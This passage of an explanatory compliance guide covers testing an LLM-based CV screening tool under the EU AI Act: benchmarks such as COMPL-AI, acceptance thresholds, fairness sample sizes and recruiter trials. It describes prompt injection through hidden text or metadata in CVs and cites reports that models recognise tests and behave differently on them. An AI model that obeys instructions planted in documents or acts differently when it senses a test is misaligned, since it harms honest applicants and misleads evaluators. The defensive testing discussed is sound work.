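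| Reviewers who approve every recommendation | A policy that requires customers to provide human review | Nothing on how recruiters behave | Show the CV before the assessment; make overruling easy; train recruiters | Include known errors in a trial with invented applicants and count how many recruiters notice |

The firm needs to set a threshold for unequal treatment before it sees the results. At the rates in the New York example (40% for men and 30% for women), 80 fewer women a month would get a recommendation than at the men's rate. Such a difference could have several causes, so the firm also needs the paired CVs. Even if names are hidden from the model, the firm's test data must include gender so that the firm can compare the rates. The firm would need the new permission in Article 4a to test for ethnic origin, but not for gender, which isn't one of the specially protected categories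 of personal data.

A made-up driving licence can put the wrong person on the shortlist, while a made-up hobby is only a nuisance, so the firm should count separately the errors that would change a recommendation. Links to the CV will expose many invented facts but not omissions, so the recruiter still needs the original document.

Hidden instructions in a CV, usually called prompt injection, mainly harm honest applicants, who drop down the ranking and never find out why. Any estimate the firm makes of the probability of this harm will go out of date, because applicants will try new wordings once the old ones stop working. A person should review flagged CVs instead of the system rejecting them automatically, since an applicant for a computer security job may have good reasons to describe such an attack.

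The supplier's policy on human review only assigns the review to somebody else. FRA found that the companies it interviewed relied heavily on human oversight to reduce risks, although one interviewee conceded that a person might just press the button and accept the AI's suggestion. The Act calls this tendency automation bias and requires the firm to design the tool so that recruiters can remain aware of it. Recruiters may agree with 99% of the tool's assessments because the tool is good or because they have stopped reading, and the firm can find out which by running a trial with known errors.

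Article 9 also requires the firm to consider how its measures affect one another. The measures against invented facts and hidden instructions both rely partly on recruiters noticing that something is wrong. If the tool produces 40 wrong summaries a month, four remain when recruiters catch 90% of them, and 36 remain when they catch 10%. Recruiters who catch so few will probably miss manipulated CVs too. The firm should therefore run the trial with recruiters early, because it can't judge what remains of the other risks until it knows how many errors they catch.

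## What benchmarks can prove about legal requirements

Public benchmark scores can be good evidence about a model, but drawing a conclusion about a legal requirement from them takes several judgements. The firm may be tempted to file such scores in place of the tests in the CV tool's risk register, because those tests will take weeks to prepare and run, and the model supplier has probably already published its scores on several benchmarks.

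### From legal text to a number

The AI Act requires a high-risk application to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it doesn't set a passing score on any test. To use a benchmark as evidence, somebody first has to decide what the legal text means in technical terms. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, made the first full attempt to do this for language models. Their treatment of discrimination shows the steps:

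| Step | Example from COMPL-AI | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | AI systems should avoid discriminatory impacts | Which provisions concern the model and which only the product |
| Technical interpretation | "Fairness": the model treats people alike whatever their sex or other protected characteristics | Whether to compare individuals or the selection rates of whole groups |
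| Measurable property | Whether a person's sex changes the model's estimate of their income | Whether income estimates resemble the decision at issue |
| Test items | Questions from two public benchmarks, DecodingTrust and FaiRLLM | Which groups, countries and languages to include |
| Score | A number from 0 to 1, averaged with other scores | How much weight each benchmark gets |
| Threshold | None | How much unfairness is acceptable |

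For the CV tool, the weakest step is the choice of which property to test. If a model's income estimates depend on a person's sex, the firm has good reason to distrust it. But a model that passes may still score applicants lower for career breaks, which the test doesn't measure.

A benchmark can also measure something other than what the law requires. Under Article 50, providers must ensure that people who interact directly with an AI system know that it is one. For this requirement, COMPL-AI uses 74 questions to test whether a model will deny being human. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.59. A company could still build a compliant chatbot on that model by putting a notice on the screen. Another company could break the rule with a model that scored perfectly by instructing it to pose as a human recruiter.

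### What COMPL-AI measures

Guldimann and colleagues started from six of the seven ethical principles listed in a recital of the Act, including transparency and technical robustness. They left out the seventh, accountability, because the Act doesn't define it. They grouped the Act's provisions under the six principles and derived 18 technical requirements, 12 of which they linked to public benchmarks.

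The other six have no benchmark score. Corrigibility, meaning how easily someone can correct or reverse an outcome, has no clear technical definition and depends heavily on the rest of the product. For explainability, Guldimann and colleagues found no adequate tool that reveals why a language model wrote a particular answer. Environmental impact and the general description of the system are facts that the provider enters in a form. COMPL-AI compiles the last two, summaries of risks and of evaluations, from its other results.

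COMPL-AI derives no technical requirement from human oversight, one of the six principles. Oversight concerns the product and the people who use it, whereas COMPL-AI tests the model on its own. This is a serious omission for the CV tool, whose other safeguards depend partly on recruiters noticing errors.

Benchmarks produced no useful result for three of the 12 requirements they covered. Guldimann and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, but could not examine the models' training data because they had no access to it. Every model scored 1 for protecting personal data, because the test failed to detect memorised data in any of them, and 0 for traceability, because none had a built-in watermark. The models' scores differed on the other nine requirements.

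The 12 models scored between 0.37 and 0.63 on fairness. GPT-4 Turbo had the best overall score, 0.84, despite scoring only 0.50 on fairness. The overall score is an average over the principles; averaging over the individual requirements instead gives 0.81. Guldimann and colleagues weighted everything equally because the Act doesn't rank its requirements. But equal weighting is also a choice, and it allows a perfect copyright score to offset a low fairness score.

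They state that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that its results have no legal force. Without official standards, they could not determine which score would be high enough. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026), which describes a dashboard for COMPL-AI results, also treats the scores as technical proxies rather than legal conclusions. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* explains that an independent interpretation of the Act gives no presumption of conformity. A provider with excellent COMPL-AI scores would therefore still have to prove conformity.

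The COMPL-AI paper concludes that nobody could currently build a high-risk system on any of the tested models. It bases this conclusion on missing public information about training, not on the models' benchmark scores. The conclusion is too strong, because the Act lets model providers give much of this information to authorities and customers without publishing it.

ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI have since rebuilt *COMPL-AI*. According to the project's online repository, they replaced benchmarks that had become too easy or that models might have seen in training. They also plan to cover the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice. The new version still lists DecodingTrust and FaiRLLM for fairness. It scores several benchmarks differently, for example by reading the model's written answer instead of the probability it assigns to each option. The developers therefore warn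 against comparing scores from the two versions, even on the same benchmark. If a supplier reports a COMPL-AI score, the firm has to ask which version produced it.

### Which risks popular benchmarks cover

While COMPL-AI starts from the law and looks for benchmarks, Bench-2-CoP, published in August 2025, starts from popular benchmarks and examines which parts of the Code of Practice their questions cover. Bench-2-CoP uses 13 of the model capabilities listed in the Code, such as helping with a cyberattack, and nine of the listed propensities, which are tendencies such as inventing facts.

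The research team chose six benchmarks, containing 194,955 questions in total, that commercial developers often report in their public documents. Experts in AI safety, ethics and regulatory compliance labelled a sample of 597 questions with every capability and propensity each question tests. They compared their labels on a fifth of the sample and settled disagreements by discussion. The team then had three language models label the same sample and chose the one that agreed most with the experts, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label all the questions. Its agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

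These are some of the results:

| Capability or propensity | Questions | What lies behind the number |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 104,640 | Over four-fifths come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 96.4% come from one benchmark, BBQ |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | Different benchmarks mean different things by reliability |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 | Almost half come from Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks |
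| Helping with cyberattacks | 31 | Nearly all are MMLU exam questions |
| Helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 17 | The same |
| Acting autonomously | 5 | |
| Evading human oversight, replicating itself, doing AI research | 0 | |

The largest number is partly due to the method. The team counted a wrong answer to a factual exam question as an invented fact, but lacking knowledge is a different problem from making things up. Similarly, the team reports that 88.2% of the questions relate to the risk of harmful manipulation, but only because it linked every question about invented facts or bias to that risk. Under the same grouping, 0.8% of the questions relate to cyberattacks and 0.4% to loss of control.

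The small numbers are also uncertain. If one question in 6,300 concerns cyberattacks, a sample of 597 probably contained none, so the comparison with the experts could not show how well Gemini recognises them. The overall picture would hardly change even if Gemini had missed nine out of ten, because there would still be only about 300 such questions in a collection of almost 195,000. The zeros are less certain, since a count of zero cannot be scaled up to allow for missed questions.

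The study covers six general benchmarks and acknowledges that developers also commission specialised tests, whose results they often keep confidential. It therefore supports only the conclusion that a model provider's scores on these popular benchmarks cannot prove it has assessed systemic risks.

Benchmarks cover bias less fully than they seem to, which could mislead the CV firm. The BBQ benchmark describes a situation that leaves the answer to a question open and checks whether the model answers with a stereotype. It covers nine protected characteristics from a mainly Western perspective, with little on combinations of them, such as being an older woman from an ethnic minority. Answering such questions is also a different task from ranking candidates.

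### Rewording the questions and simulating use

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, wanted to let people without technical training inspect the evidence behind safety ratings. They took 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, sorted them under the Code's four systemic risks (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control), and then tested 18 models.

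Emmerson and colleagues gave each model every item in several forms. They used the published wording only for comparison, because the models may have seen it in training. They also reworded the item, changed its level of formality, framed the request differently, and asked the model to reconsider its answer. Finally, they put the request into a simulated workplace with instructions, background documents and a conversation history. Another language model wrote these scenarios.

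The changes in wording and framing moved the models' average scores by at most 3.5 points out of 100, but the simulated workplace moved some by far more. On the published wording, Qwen 3.7 Flash scored 81 for safe behaviour and GPT 5.6 Sol scored 80. In the simulated workplace, Qwen's score fell to 64 and GPT's rose to 88. A customer who relied on the published items would have seen no real difference between the two models.

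Emmerson and colleagues also calculated a worst-case score, which counts only the model's lowest result on each item across all the altered forms. These scores were 14 to 37 points below the average. Part of this drop is probably chance. A model that behaves safely nine times out of ten, whatever the wording, has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, probability of doing so in all of five attempts, so its worst-case score would be 31 points below its average. Repeating the unchanged item five times would show how much of the drop is due to the altered wording.

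Two language models scored the answers that no fixed rule could score, and agreed with human raters almost as well as the human raters agreed with each other (kappa of 0.78 and 0.79, against 0.82). A human rater also compared 96 altered items with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm. The figure was only 67% for manipulation, the category where wording matters most.

The dashboard that displays the results lets users choose how much a model's capability should count against it, because a more capable model could do more damage. With a safety score *s*, a capability score *c* and a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the result is

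score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w.

Suppose one model has a safety score of 85 and a capability score of 60, and a weaker model has scores of 70 and 20. If capability doesn't count (*w* = 0), the first model scores higher, by 85 to 70. At *w* = 0.5, the weaker model scores higher, by 75 to 58. Both results are correct calculations from the same evidence, so anyone who quotes such a score has to give the weight as well.

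Readers don't always notice such limits. Of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only ten said they understood what it did *not* represent. Emmerson and colleagues state that the scores don't measure legal compliance. Their pipeline includes benchmarks chosen for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which the six benchmarks in Bench-2-CoP hardly cover. It leaves the published wording out of the score and doesn't test for unfair hiring, which is not one of the four risks.

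### Evaluating the evaluation

Readers cannot tell from a score of 0.8 whether the test was any good. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines tests of the AI system with checks on the tests themselves. These checks cover whether each test measures what it is supposed to, whether the results hold up when someone repeats it, and whether the questions have leaked into training data. Evaluators must publish the statistical uncertainty with each score, and an outsider repeats 2% of the evaluations.

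The framework has eight dimensions: capability, robustness, safety, fairness, transparency, governance, oversight and efficiency. Evaluators convert each score to a band from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent) and report the dimensions separately, so a high score in one can't offset a low score in another. Some failures override the normal bands. For example, a system that takes unsafe actions in at least 20% of cases gets a 0 for safety, however well it does on other safety tests.

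Unlike COMPL-AI, the framework is mainly for complete systems, including their instructions, tools and safeguards. It covers oversight, but its tests of whether a person can interrupt or overrule the system are meant for software that acts on its own. For a system like the CV tool, which only writes assessments, the framework checks whether the model declines to answer or refers a case to a person when it should. It doesn't check whether recruiters read the assessments.

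The bands also require caution. An accuracy of 80% counts as "excellent", although for the CV tool it could mean 400 wrong assessments a month. The same performance expressed as a 20% error rate falls into band 1, "below expectations", on the framework's scale for rates that should be low. The framework assigns each measure to one scale in advance, so an evaluator can't choose the one that gives the better rating, but this doesn't make the thresholds suitable for hiring.

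Raza and colleagues call for more work to adapt the thresholds to particular uses. They don't intend the framework to replace a legal conformity assessment, and they haven't yet tested whether systems with good profiles cause fewer problems in use. Their table of legal provisions mostly covers the duties of model providers, so the CV firm would have to work out the links to its own duties.

### Why a good score may mislead

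When a benchmark's questions or answers appear in training data, a model can answer correctly from memory. If it has memorised 30% of the answers and would get 60% of the remaining questions right, it scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%, which is 12 points too high. Raza and colleagues discard a benchmark only if its contamination reaches 40%, so they would probably accept this score. Outsiders rarely have access to the training data, so it is hard for them to tell how much of a benchmark is contaminated.

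A benchmark also loses its value for comparing models when most of them score close to the maximum, which researchers call saturation. On a test with 150 questions, a score of 95% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, so two models that score 94% and 96% could easily swap places on a different set of similar questions.

Benchmark scores also depend on how the test is run. Raza and colleagues point out that one change in the wording of a prompt can alter both the scores and the ranking of models. Evaluators can score a multiple-choice question from the model's written answer or from the probabilities it assigns to the options, and the results may differ. Customers can't see those probabilities for many hosted models, so they may be unable to reproduce a supplier's score even with the same questions.

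The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that models increasingly recognise some tasks as tests and behave differently on them than in use. This is a particular problem when testing for bias. Two CVs that are identical except for a male and a female name look very much like a test, and a model that rates them equally may not do the same with ordinary applications. A firm can't solve this by asking more questions of the same kind.

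Bengio and colleagues also write that, more generally, test conditions differ from real use and benchmarks fail to capture the risks of new uses. The scores from the simulated workplaces support this, although they come from another artificial test. Better evidence would come from comparing benchmark scores with errors and complaints in actual products. Without that comparison, nobody knows how many wrong assessments the CV firm would avoid by using a model that scores ten points higher on a public test.

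### What benchmarks are good for

Despite these problems, companies and governments partly rely on such evaluations when they decide whether a model should be released. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, so well-chosen benchmark results are direct evidence that providers have done part of their duty. For the CV firm, the same results are indirect evidence about a component.

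Benchmark results also take little work to produce. An engineer can run the whole COMPL-AI suite on a hosted model with a single command and then read a log of every question and answer. An outsider who has the same questions, settings and model version can repeat the run and check the result. An audit's findings, by contrast, depend in large part on whom the auditors interview and what they notice.

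Benchmarks are most useful to the firm before it chooses a model. It can compare ten models on the same questions and then build a trial version with each of two, since it can't build its tool on all ten. In the original COMPL-AI results, Mistral-7B scored 0.27 for resistance to attacks such as hidden instructions, while Claude 3 Opus scored 0.80. Both models are old now, but a gap that large would be a good reason not to use the lower-scoring model in a tool that reads documents written by strangers.

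A bad score is usually more informative than a good one. If a model follows simple hidden instructions in a public test, the firm has found a weakness that it must deal with, even if the model does well otherwise. If the model resists them all, applicants may still find a wording that works. The firm can therefore use benchmarks to reject a model or to decide what to test first, but not to remove a risk from its register. A sudden fall in a score that the firm calculates itself, using the same questions and settings, is an early warning that the model or the service may have changed.

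The table compares what the firm would get from a public benchmark and from the outside audit in its plan:

| | Benchmark | Application audit |
|---|---|---|
| Object tested | Usually the model alone, with the benchmark's own prompts | The CV tool, with the firm's instructions, real or realistic CVs, and recruiters |
| Link to purpose | Indirect: somebody has to argue that the questions resemble the tool's task | Direct: the auditor sets the criteria for screening job applicants |
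| Repeatability | High, if the questions, settings and model version stay the same | Lower: the auditor can repeat the measurements, but interviews and judgements will vary |
| Cost | Low: computing costs and some of an engineer's time | Much higher: test data, recruiters' time and the auditor's fee |
| What a regulator may conclude | This model version achieved this score under these conditions; a bad score is a reason to ask questions, and a good one doesn't establish that the tool complies | The evidence does or doesn't support specific claims about this version of the tool; the regulator can still disagree with the criteria or the thresholds |

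## Testing the application in its intended use

The risk register for the CV tool contains a test for each risk but no pass marks. The firm has to set these pass marks, which the European Commission's *Article 9* calls "probabilistic thresholds", before its engineers start testing in May 2027.

### From a risk to an acceptance test

An acceptance test fixes five things in advance: which cases count, what the testers measure, which value is good enough, how many cases they need, and what they will conclude from each possible result. For the risk of invented facts, the firm could write:

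| Part | Invented facts in a CV summary |
|---|---|
| Population | CVs that employers received in the past year, except those the engineers used when writing the instructions |
| Metric | Share of summaries with an invented fact that could change the recommendation |
| Threshold | Below 1% |
| Sample size | 473 CVs, drawn at random |
| Decision rule | Pass with no more than one such summary; otherwise find the cause and repeat the test on new CVs |

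The sample size follows from the threshold. If 1% of all summaries had such an error, a sample of 473 would have only a 5% chance of containing at most one, so a pass is fairly strong evidence that the true rate is lower. The firm could instead check 299 summaries and pass the tool only if none has such an error. That is less work, but a good tool with an error rate of 0.2% would then pass only 55% of the time, compared with 76% with the larger sample.

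The 1% threshold is a judgement. At 2,000 applications a month, it allows up to 20 summaries that could lead to an applicant being wrongly denied or given an interview, and the firm has to explain why that is acceptable.

A rule written in advance matters most when the tool fails. Suppose a faulty version has a 20% chance of passing. If the engineers reword the instructions five times without fixing the fault, and test each version on new CVs, there is a 67% chance that at least one passes. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and require a record of each one.

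Retesting on the same CVs is worse, because the engineers will have fitted the instructions to them. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, found a related problem when it audited recruitment tools. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI in recruitment*, providers generally kept training and test data apart, but one may have used the same data for both.

### What "accurate" leaves open

*Article 15* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a high-risk application to maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout its life. The provider must declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use, so employers will see what the provider chose to measure.

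Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, identify four choices behind any accuracy figure: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and which result to accept. All four involve value judgments as well as statistics. Their example is a skin cancer detection app that claims 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app which never reported a case could score about as well.

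The same thing can happen in hiring. Suppose experienced recruiters would invite 400 of a month's 2,000 applicants. A tool that recommended nobody would be 80% accurate. Two more useful tools could look like this:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants recommended | 300 | 500 |
| Suitable applicants among them | 280 | 380 |
| Suitable applicants missed | 120 | 20 |
| Accuracy (share of correct decisions) | 93% | 93% |
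| Precision (share of recommended applicants who are suitable) | 93% | 76% |
| Recall (share of suitable applicants whom the tool recommends) | 70% | 95% |

Tool A saves recruiters time, while Tool B gives another 100 suitable people a chance each month. Accuracy treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, so a firm can use it to avoid choosing between them. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.80 for Tool A and 0.84 for Tool B, but it doesn't show whom the errors affect. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour reporting the metrics separately. The Act's documentation rules already require providers to justify their metrics and to report accuracy for particular groups of people.

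Test data raise a similar problem. The firm can sample women, older applicants and Polish CVs in the right proportions, but the sample may still include few people from combinations of these groups. If women over 50 with Polish CVs make up 5% of applicants, a sample of 473 will contain about 24 of them, too few to estimate their error rate reliably.

Hiring also has no equivalent of the laboratory test that can settle whether a mole is cancerous. A candidate's suitability is a matter of the recruiter's opinion, and employers never learn how rejected candidates would have performed. Two recruiters should therefore judge each test CV independently, without seeing the tool's output. If they agree on only 85% of CVs, a tool that agrees with one of them on 93% has mostly learned to imitate that recruiter.

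To set the threshold, a provider can compare its product with people doing the same task, but it must decide whether to use the average person or the best one. A tool that replaces the recruiter's first reading should probably meet a higher standard than one that offers a second opinion. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the planned European standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, to prescribe procedures and let providers set the thresholds. If so, an authority checking the firm's 1% threshold will have little to compare it with except the firm's reasons for choosing it.

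### A framework for verification

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* can help the firm find gaps in its test plan. It groups the Act's duties into 11 requirements, breaks these down into 48 sub-requirements and links them to 66 verification activities. An activity is either a control, which checks that a procedure, document or safeguard is in place, or a test, which produces evidence of how the system behaves. Each also has at least one target:

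| Target | Activities | Of which tests | Example for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 17 | 6 | Look for groups missing from the CVs |
| Model | 9 | 4 | Compare the model's stated confidence with how often it is right |
| Process | 45 | 8 | Check who is responsible for each step |
| Final product | 25 | 6 | Try to manipulate the tool |

Many activities have several targets, so the rows add up to more than 66. Only 13 of the 66 activities are tests. All seven activities for human oversight are controls, so an assessor would confirm that a recruiter *can* overrule the tool without finding out whether recruiters do so when it is wrong. The framework applies fairness metrics to data, model and process but not to the final product, although the firm's own instructions could cause results to differ between men and women. It also sets no pass marks. For the fairness item, the assessor verifies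 that somebody applies such metrics, so a firm could satisfy it with terrible results.

The only case study is an ongoing project with the Swedish vehicle manufacturer Scania, on software that detects cyberattacks in vehicle networks. The team had tried some activities, such as simulated attacks, but described others as future work. The study doesn't test whether two assessors would reach the same conclusion, or whether the framework works for an application whose model belongs to another company.

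### The fairness test for the CV tool

Suppose a tool recommends 30% of men and 24% of women for the shortlist, a ratio of 0.80. To detect this difference, the firm can compare two separate groups of real applicants, or pairs of CVs that differ only in signals of gender.

For separate groups, the number of CVs needed from each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shortlisting rates. The 1.96 belongs to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which raises a false alarm about 5% of the time when there is no difference. The 0.84 belongs to a power of 80%, the probability of detecting a difference of the assumed size. With 0.30 and 0.24, the formula gives about 855 men and 855 women. One month's applications, 1,200 from men and 800 from women, would give a power of about 85%.

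For matched pairs, let b be the share of pairs in which the tool recommends only the man, and c the share in which it recommends only the woman. The number of pairs is

n = [1.96 × √(b + c) + 0.84 × √(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)².

If the application favours the man in 8% of pairs and the woman in 2%, the net difference is again six percentage points, but the firm needs only about 216 pairs, or 432 CVs. Experience and education are the same within each pair, so they add no noise to the comparison. The pairs should come from 216 different CVs, since ten versions of one CV mostly repeat the same information.

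Language models can also give different answers to the same CV. If random variation adds three percentage points to both b and c, the firm needs about 347 pairs. The firm should first measure this variation by running the same CVs twice.

The register's plan to hide names from the model would make pairs that differ only in the name identical, so the test has to vary the signals that remain, such as membership of a women's football team. In Polish, verbs can also reveal gender, because a man who managed a team writes "kierowałem" and a woman writes "kierowałam". Career breaks need to be tested in separate pairs, because they also change how much experience the applicant has.

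Comparing separate groups can show how differently the tool treats the men and women who actually apply, but not why, since the two groups may differ in experience or apply for different jobs. Equal rates don't prove the tool is fair either, because the women might be better qualified. Testing matched pairs that differ only in a signal of gender can show that the signal changes the recommendation. This method can't measure the difference in real shortlisting rates or detect harm from a signal that the testers didn't vary.

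The firm still needs a rule for deciding whether these results are good enough. If it passes its tool whenever the difference isn't statistically significant, it benefits from testing too few CVs. With only 100 per group, a tool with a true ratio of 0.80 would pass about 84% of the time. A better rule is to pass the tool only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio lies above the threshold. Under this rule, a tool that recommends 30% of both men and women needs about 740 CVs per group for an 80% chance of passing. If the true ratio is 0.90, it needs about 2,850, or three and a half months of applications from women. Meeting the US threshold of 0.80 gives the firm no protection under EU law, where a smaller gap can also be discrimination.

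Real audits have these limits. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2026) covers Eightfold's AI Interviewer, which interviews job candidates. The auditor issued a favourable opinion but noted that there was too little historical data on race and ethnicity. To test for bias in those categories, language models played the candidates, and only the candidates' names signalled their race or ethnicity. The result therefore provides little evidence about how the tool handles accents, schools or career paths that differ between groups.

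A pooled result can also hide bad outcomes for particular jobs. eWeek's *Stanford Study* describes research on 4 million applications to 156 employers that used Pymetrics, a platform that assesses candidates with online games. The research found an adverse impact on Black applicants in about one position in ten, and on Asian applicants in about one in twenty. Fortune (2026) reports the researchers' warning that a tool used by many employers can produce patterns of systemic rejection, since an applicant may be assessed by the same software at other employers. The CV firm can't test every position before release, because collecting 855 CVs from women would take 21 months for a type of job that attracts 40 women a month.

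### Testing the whole application

The model performs one step in the CV tool. Other software extracts text from the file, removes the name, retrieves the vacancy and displays the result. Testers who see only the final assessment may find an error without knowing which step caused it.

AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes an application at Changi General Hospital in Singapore that summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up. The tester initially compared the final output with an expert's answer, then added two checks inside the application. The first was whether the model had extracted the right facts, and the second was whether its recommendation matched the one the medical guideline's decision tree gives for those facts. Ordinary scripts could do both checks without another language model as judge.

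For the CV tool, such tests could include:

| Part | Test | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | The same CV in one column, in two columns and as a scan | The recommendation changes |
| Retrieval | Two employers with similar vacancies | The tool applies the wrong employer's criteria |
| Name filter | Names in email addresses, references and file names | A name reaches the model |
| Hidden instructions | Weak CVs with white text, tiny text or altered metadata | The rating rises above that of the clean CV |
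| Filter for suspicious text | Honest CVs from computer security specialists | The filter blocks them without human review |
| Connected tools | A CV that asks for other applicants' data | The tool retrieves or sends them |
| Model service | An empty or incomplete answer | The recruiter sees a rating anyway |

Several of these tests concern robustness, which Article 15 also requires. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes deliberate attacks from ordinary changes in the input, such as the different images a new X-ray machine produces. A new CV template could have a similar effect on the firm's tool. The tool's outputs can also change its later inputs. If it retrieves past hires as examples, and recruiters hired them on its advice, the examples will gradually include more of the kind of people it already recommends, even though nobody retrains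 the model.

A large sample gives less assurance against hidden instructions. If 300 known wordings all fail, probably fewer than 1% of wordings *of that kind* work, but an applicant who wants to cheat doesn't pick one at random. Testers should keep changing an attack in response to the tool's answers, and record how much effort they spent before they stopped.

### Whether recruiters catch planted errors

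The firm's trial with recruiters should use the normal interface and time limit, but with invented applicants so that no real person loses an interview. Ten recruiters could review 30 applicants each. Three of the assessments would contain a planted error, such as a made-up driving licence, an omitted qualification or a low rating for a strong candidate. The other 27 would be correct, so that recruiters couldn't get a perfect score by overruling every assessment.

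A comparison group should review the same CVs without the tool. If that group chooses better candidates, the tool is making human judgement worse, however many errors the recruiters catch. To test one of the safeguards in its register, the firm can also show half the recruiters the CV first and the other half the assessment first.

If the recruiters catch 24 of the 30 errors, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 63% to 90%. The true uncertainty is larger, because errors reviewed by the same recruiter aren't independent. The firm could plant more errors, but recruiters who see an error in every third assessment will probably read more carefully than they normally would. Telling them it is a trial may have the same effect. The firm should treat the result as a best case and use the lower end of the interval to estimate the remaining risk.

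Written rules can't replace testing an application in its intended use. ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* describes an employer whose tool marks candidates green, amber or red. Recruiters are free to disagree with the tool, since a green mark doesn't guarantee an interview and a red one doesn't rule it out. The employer would still need a trial to find out whether recruiters notice when the tool is wrong.

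### Pilots with real applications

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot is the broadest of the published exercises discussed here. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's media and technology authority, launched it in February 2025 with 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications and 16 testing firms. The participants came from nine jurisdictions. Sixteen of the applications were already live, some only for selected users, and people reviewed the output of 12.

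The applications ranged from a coding assistant to an airport chatbot. Most organisations worried about inaccurate or unstable answers, and fewer worried about breaches of industry rules or unsafe content. Testers mostly wrote their own test cases and rarely used public benchmarks, except for general risks such as offensive content. The tester of Tookitaki's anti-money-laundering assistant, for example, took 100 ordinary queries and introduced missing values, wrong numbers and faulty logic.

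Test data was the most common difficulty, affecting 13 of the 17 cases. Five teams had trouble with access to the application or its speed, five with confidentiality, and four with seeing enough of what happened inside the application. Many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and most testers ran a few hundred cases. Testing on that scale would be enough for the CV firm's 216 pairs, but not for 2,850 CVs per group.

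Most teams used language models as judges, usually alongside human reviewers. The CV firm will be tempted to do the same, since checking 473 summaries at five minutes each takes about 39 hours. Before relying on a judge, the firm should have people check a sample of its verdicts, including some that found no error. A judge from the same model family as the tool might also overlook the kinds of errors the tool makes.

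A guest article by Guardrails AI in the pilot's report states that it takes about 10,000 prompts to have 99.99% confidence of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. The correct number is about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the probability of seeing at least one such failure is only 63%.

The organisers didn't ask for the test results, so the pilot documents how companies test rather than how many applications passed or improved. The pilot's successor has been matching companies with testers since July 2025, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

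The pilot also included a hiring tool. In AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025), the testing firm Fairly AI examined software from the Taiwanese company Mind Interview that scores candidates' answers to three interview questions. Fairly AI kept the answers fixed, varied the candidates' sex and race, and required an impact ratio of at least 0.80. It ran the scoring several times because the results varied, and found it hard to create realistic profiles that differed only in sex and race.

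Like the matched pairs, this design can detect a direct response to sex or race, but because the answers are identical, it can't detect a preference for a style of answer that one group uses more often. The tolerance is generous, since a ratio of 0.80 between candidates who gave the *same* answers would be hard to justify. Fairly AI also tested quality by checking that good answers scored above the average and bad ones below it, but a rather crude scorer could pass that test.

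Fairly AI left security out of the tests because only the employer uses the software. But candidates write the answers that the model reads, so any candidate could include an instruction to award full marks.

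## Organising evidence into a technical file

By the end of August 2027, the firm with the CV tool should have the supplier's replies, a risk register, its own test results and an outside auditor's report. These will probably be scattered across mailboxes, spreadsheets and a code repository. The AI Act requires the firm to turn them into a technical file. An authority may open that file years later, after the engineers who ran the tests have left, so it has to make sense without their help.

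### What the file must contain

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up the file before release and keep it up to date. In the amended text, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, the file has to demonstrate compliance and give authorities what they need to check it. Annex IV sets the minimum content:

| Annex IV | What the CV firm would file |
|---|---|
| 1. General description | Purpose, version, the recruiter's screen, instructions for use |
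| 2. Components and development | The supplier's documents, the firm's instructions to the model, design choices, test reports |
| 3. Functioning and control | Error rates by language and group, known limitations |
| 4. Choice of performance metrics | Why the firm reports precision and recall separately |
| 5. Risk management | The risk register and the decisions on remaining risks |
| 6. Changes over the life cycle | A dated list of changes to the tool |
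| 7. Standards applied | Any harmonised standards, and the firm's own methods where there are none |
| 8. Declaration of conformity | A copy of the signed declaration |
| 9. Performance after release | The monitoring plan |

Point 2 matters most for an application built on a rented model. It requires the provider to describe any pre-trained systems it took from others and how it used, integrated or modified them. If the supplier refused to answer a question about bias, the refusal belongs here, next to the test that the provider ran instead. Point 2 also requires the responsible people to date and sign all test reports.

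Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form that the Commission has to create, and the 2026 amendment extended this option to somewhat larger "small mid-caps". The form can save these companies some writing, but they still have to show that the product complies.

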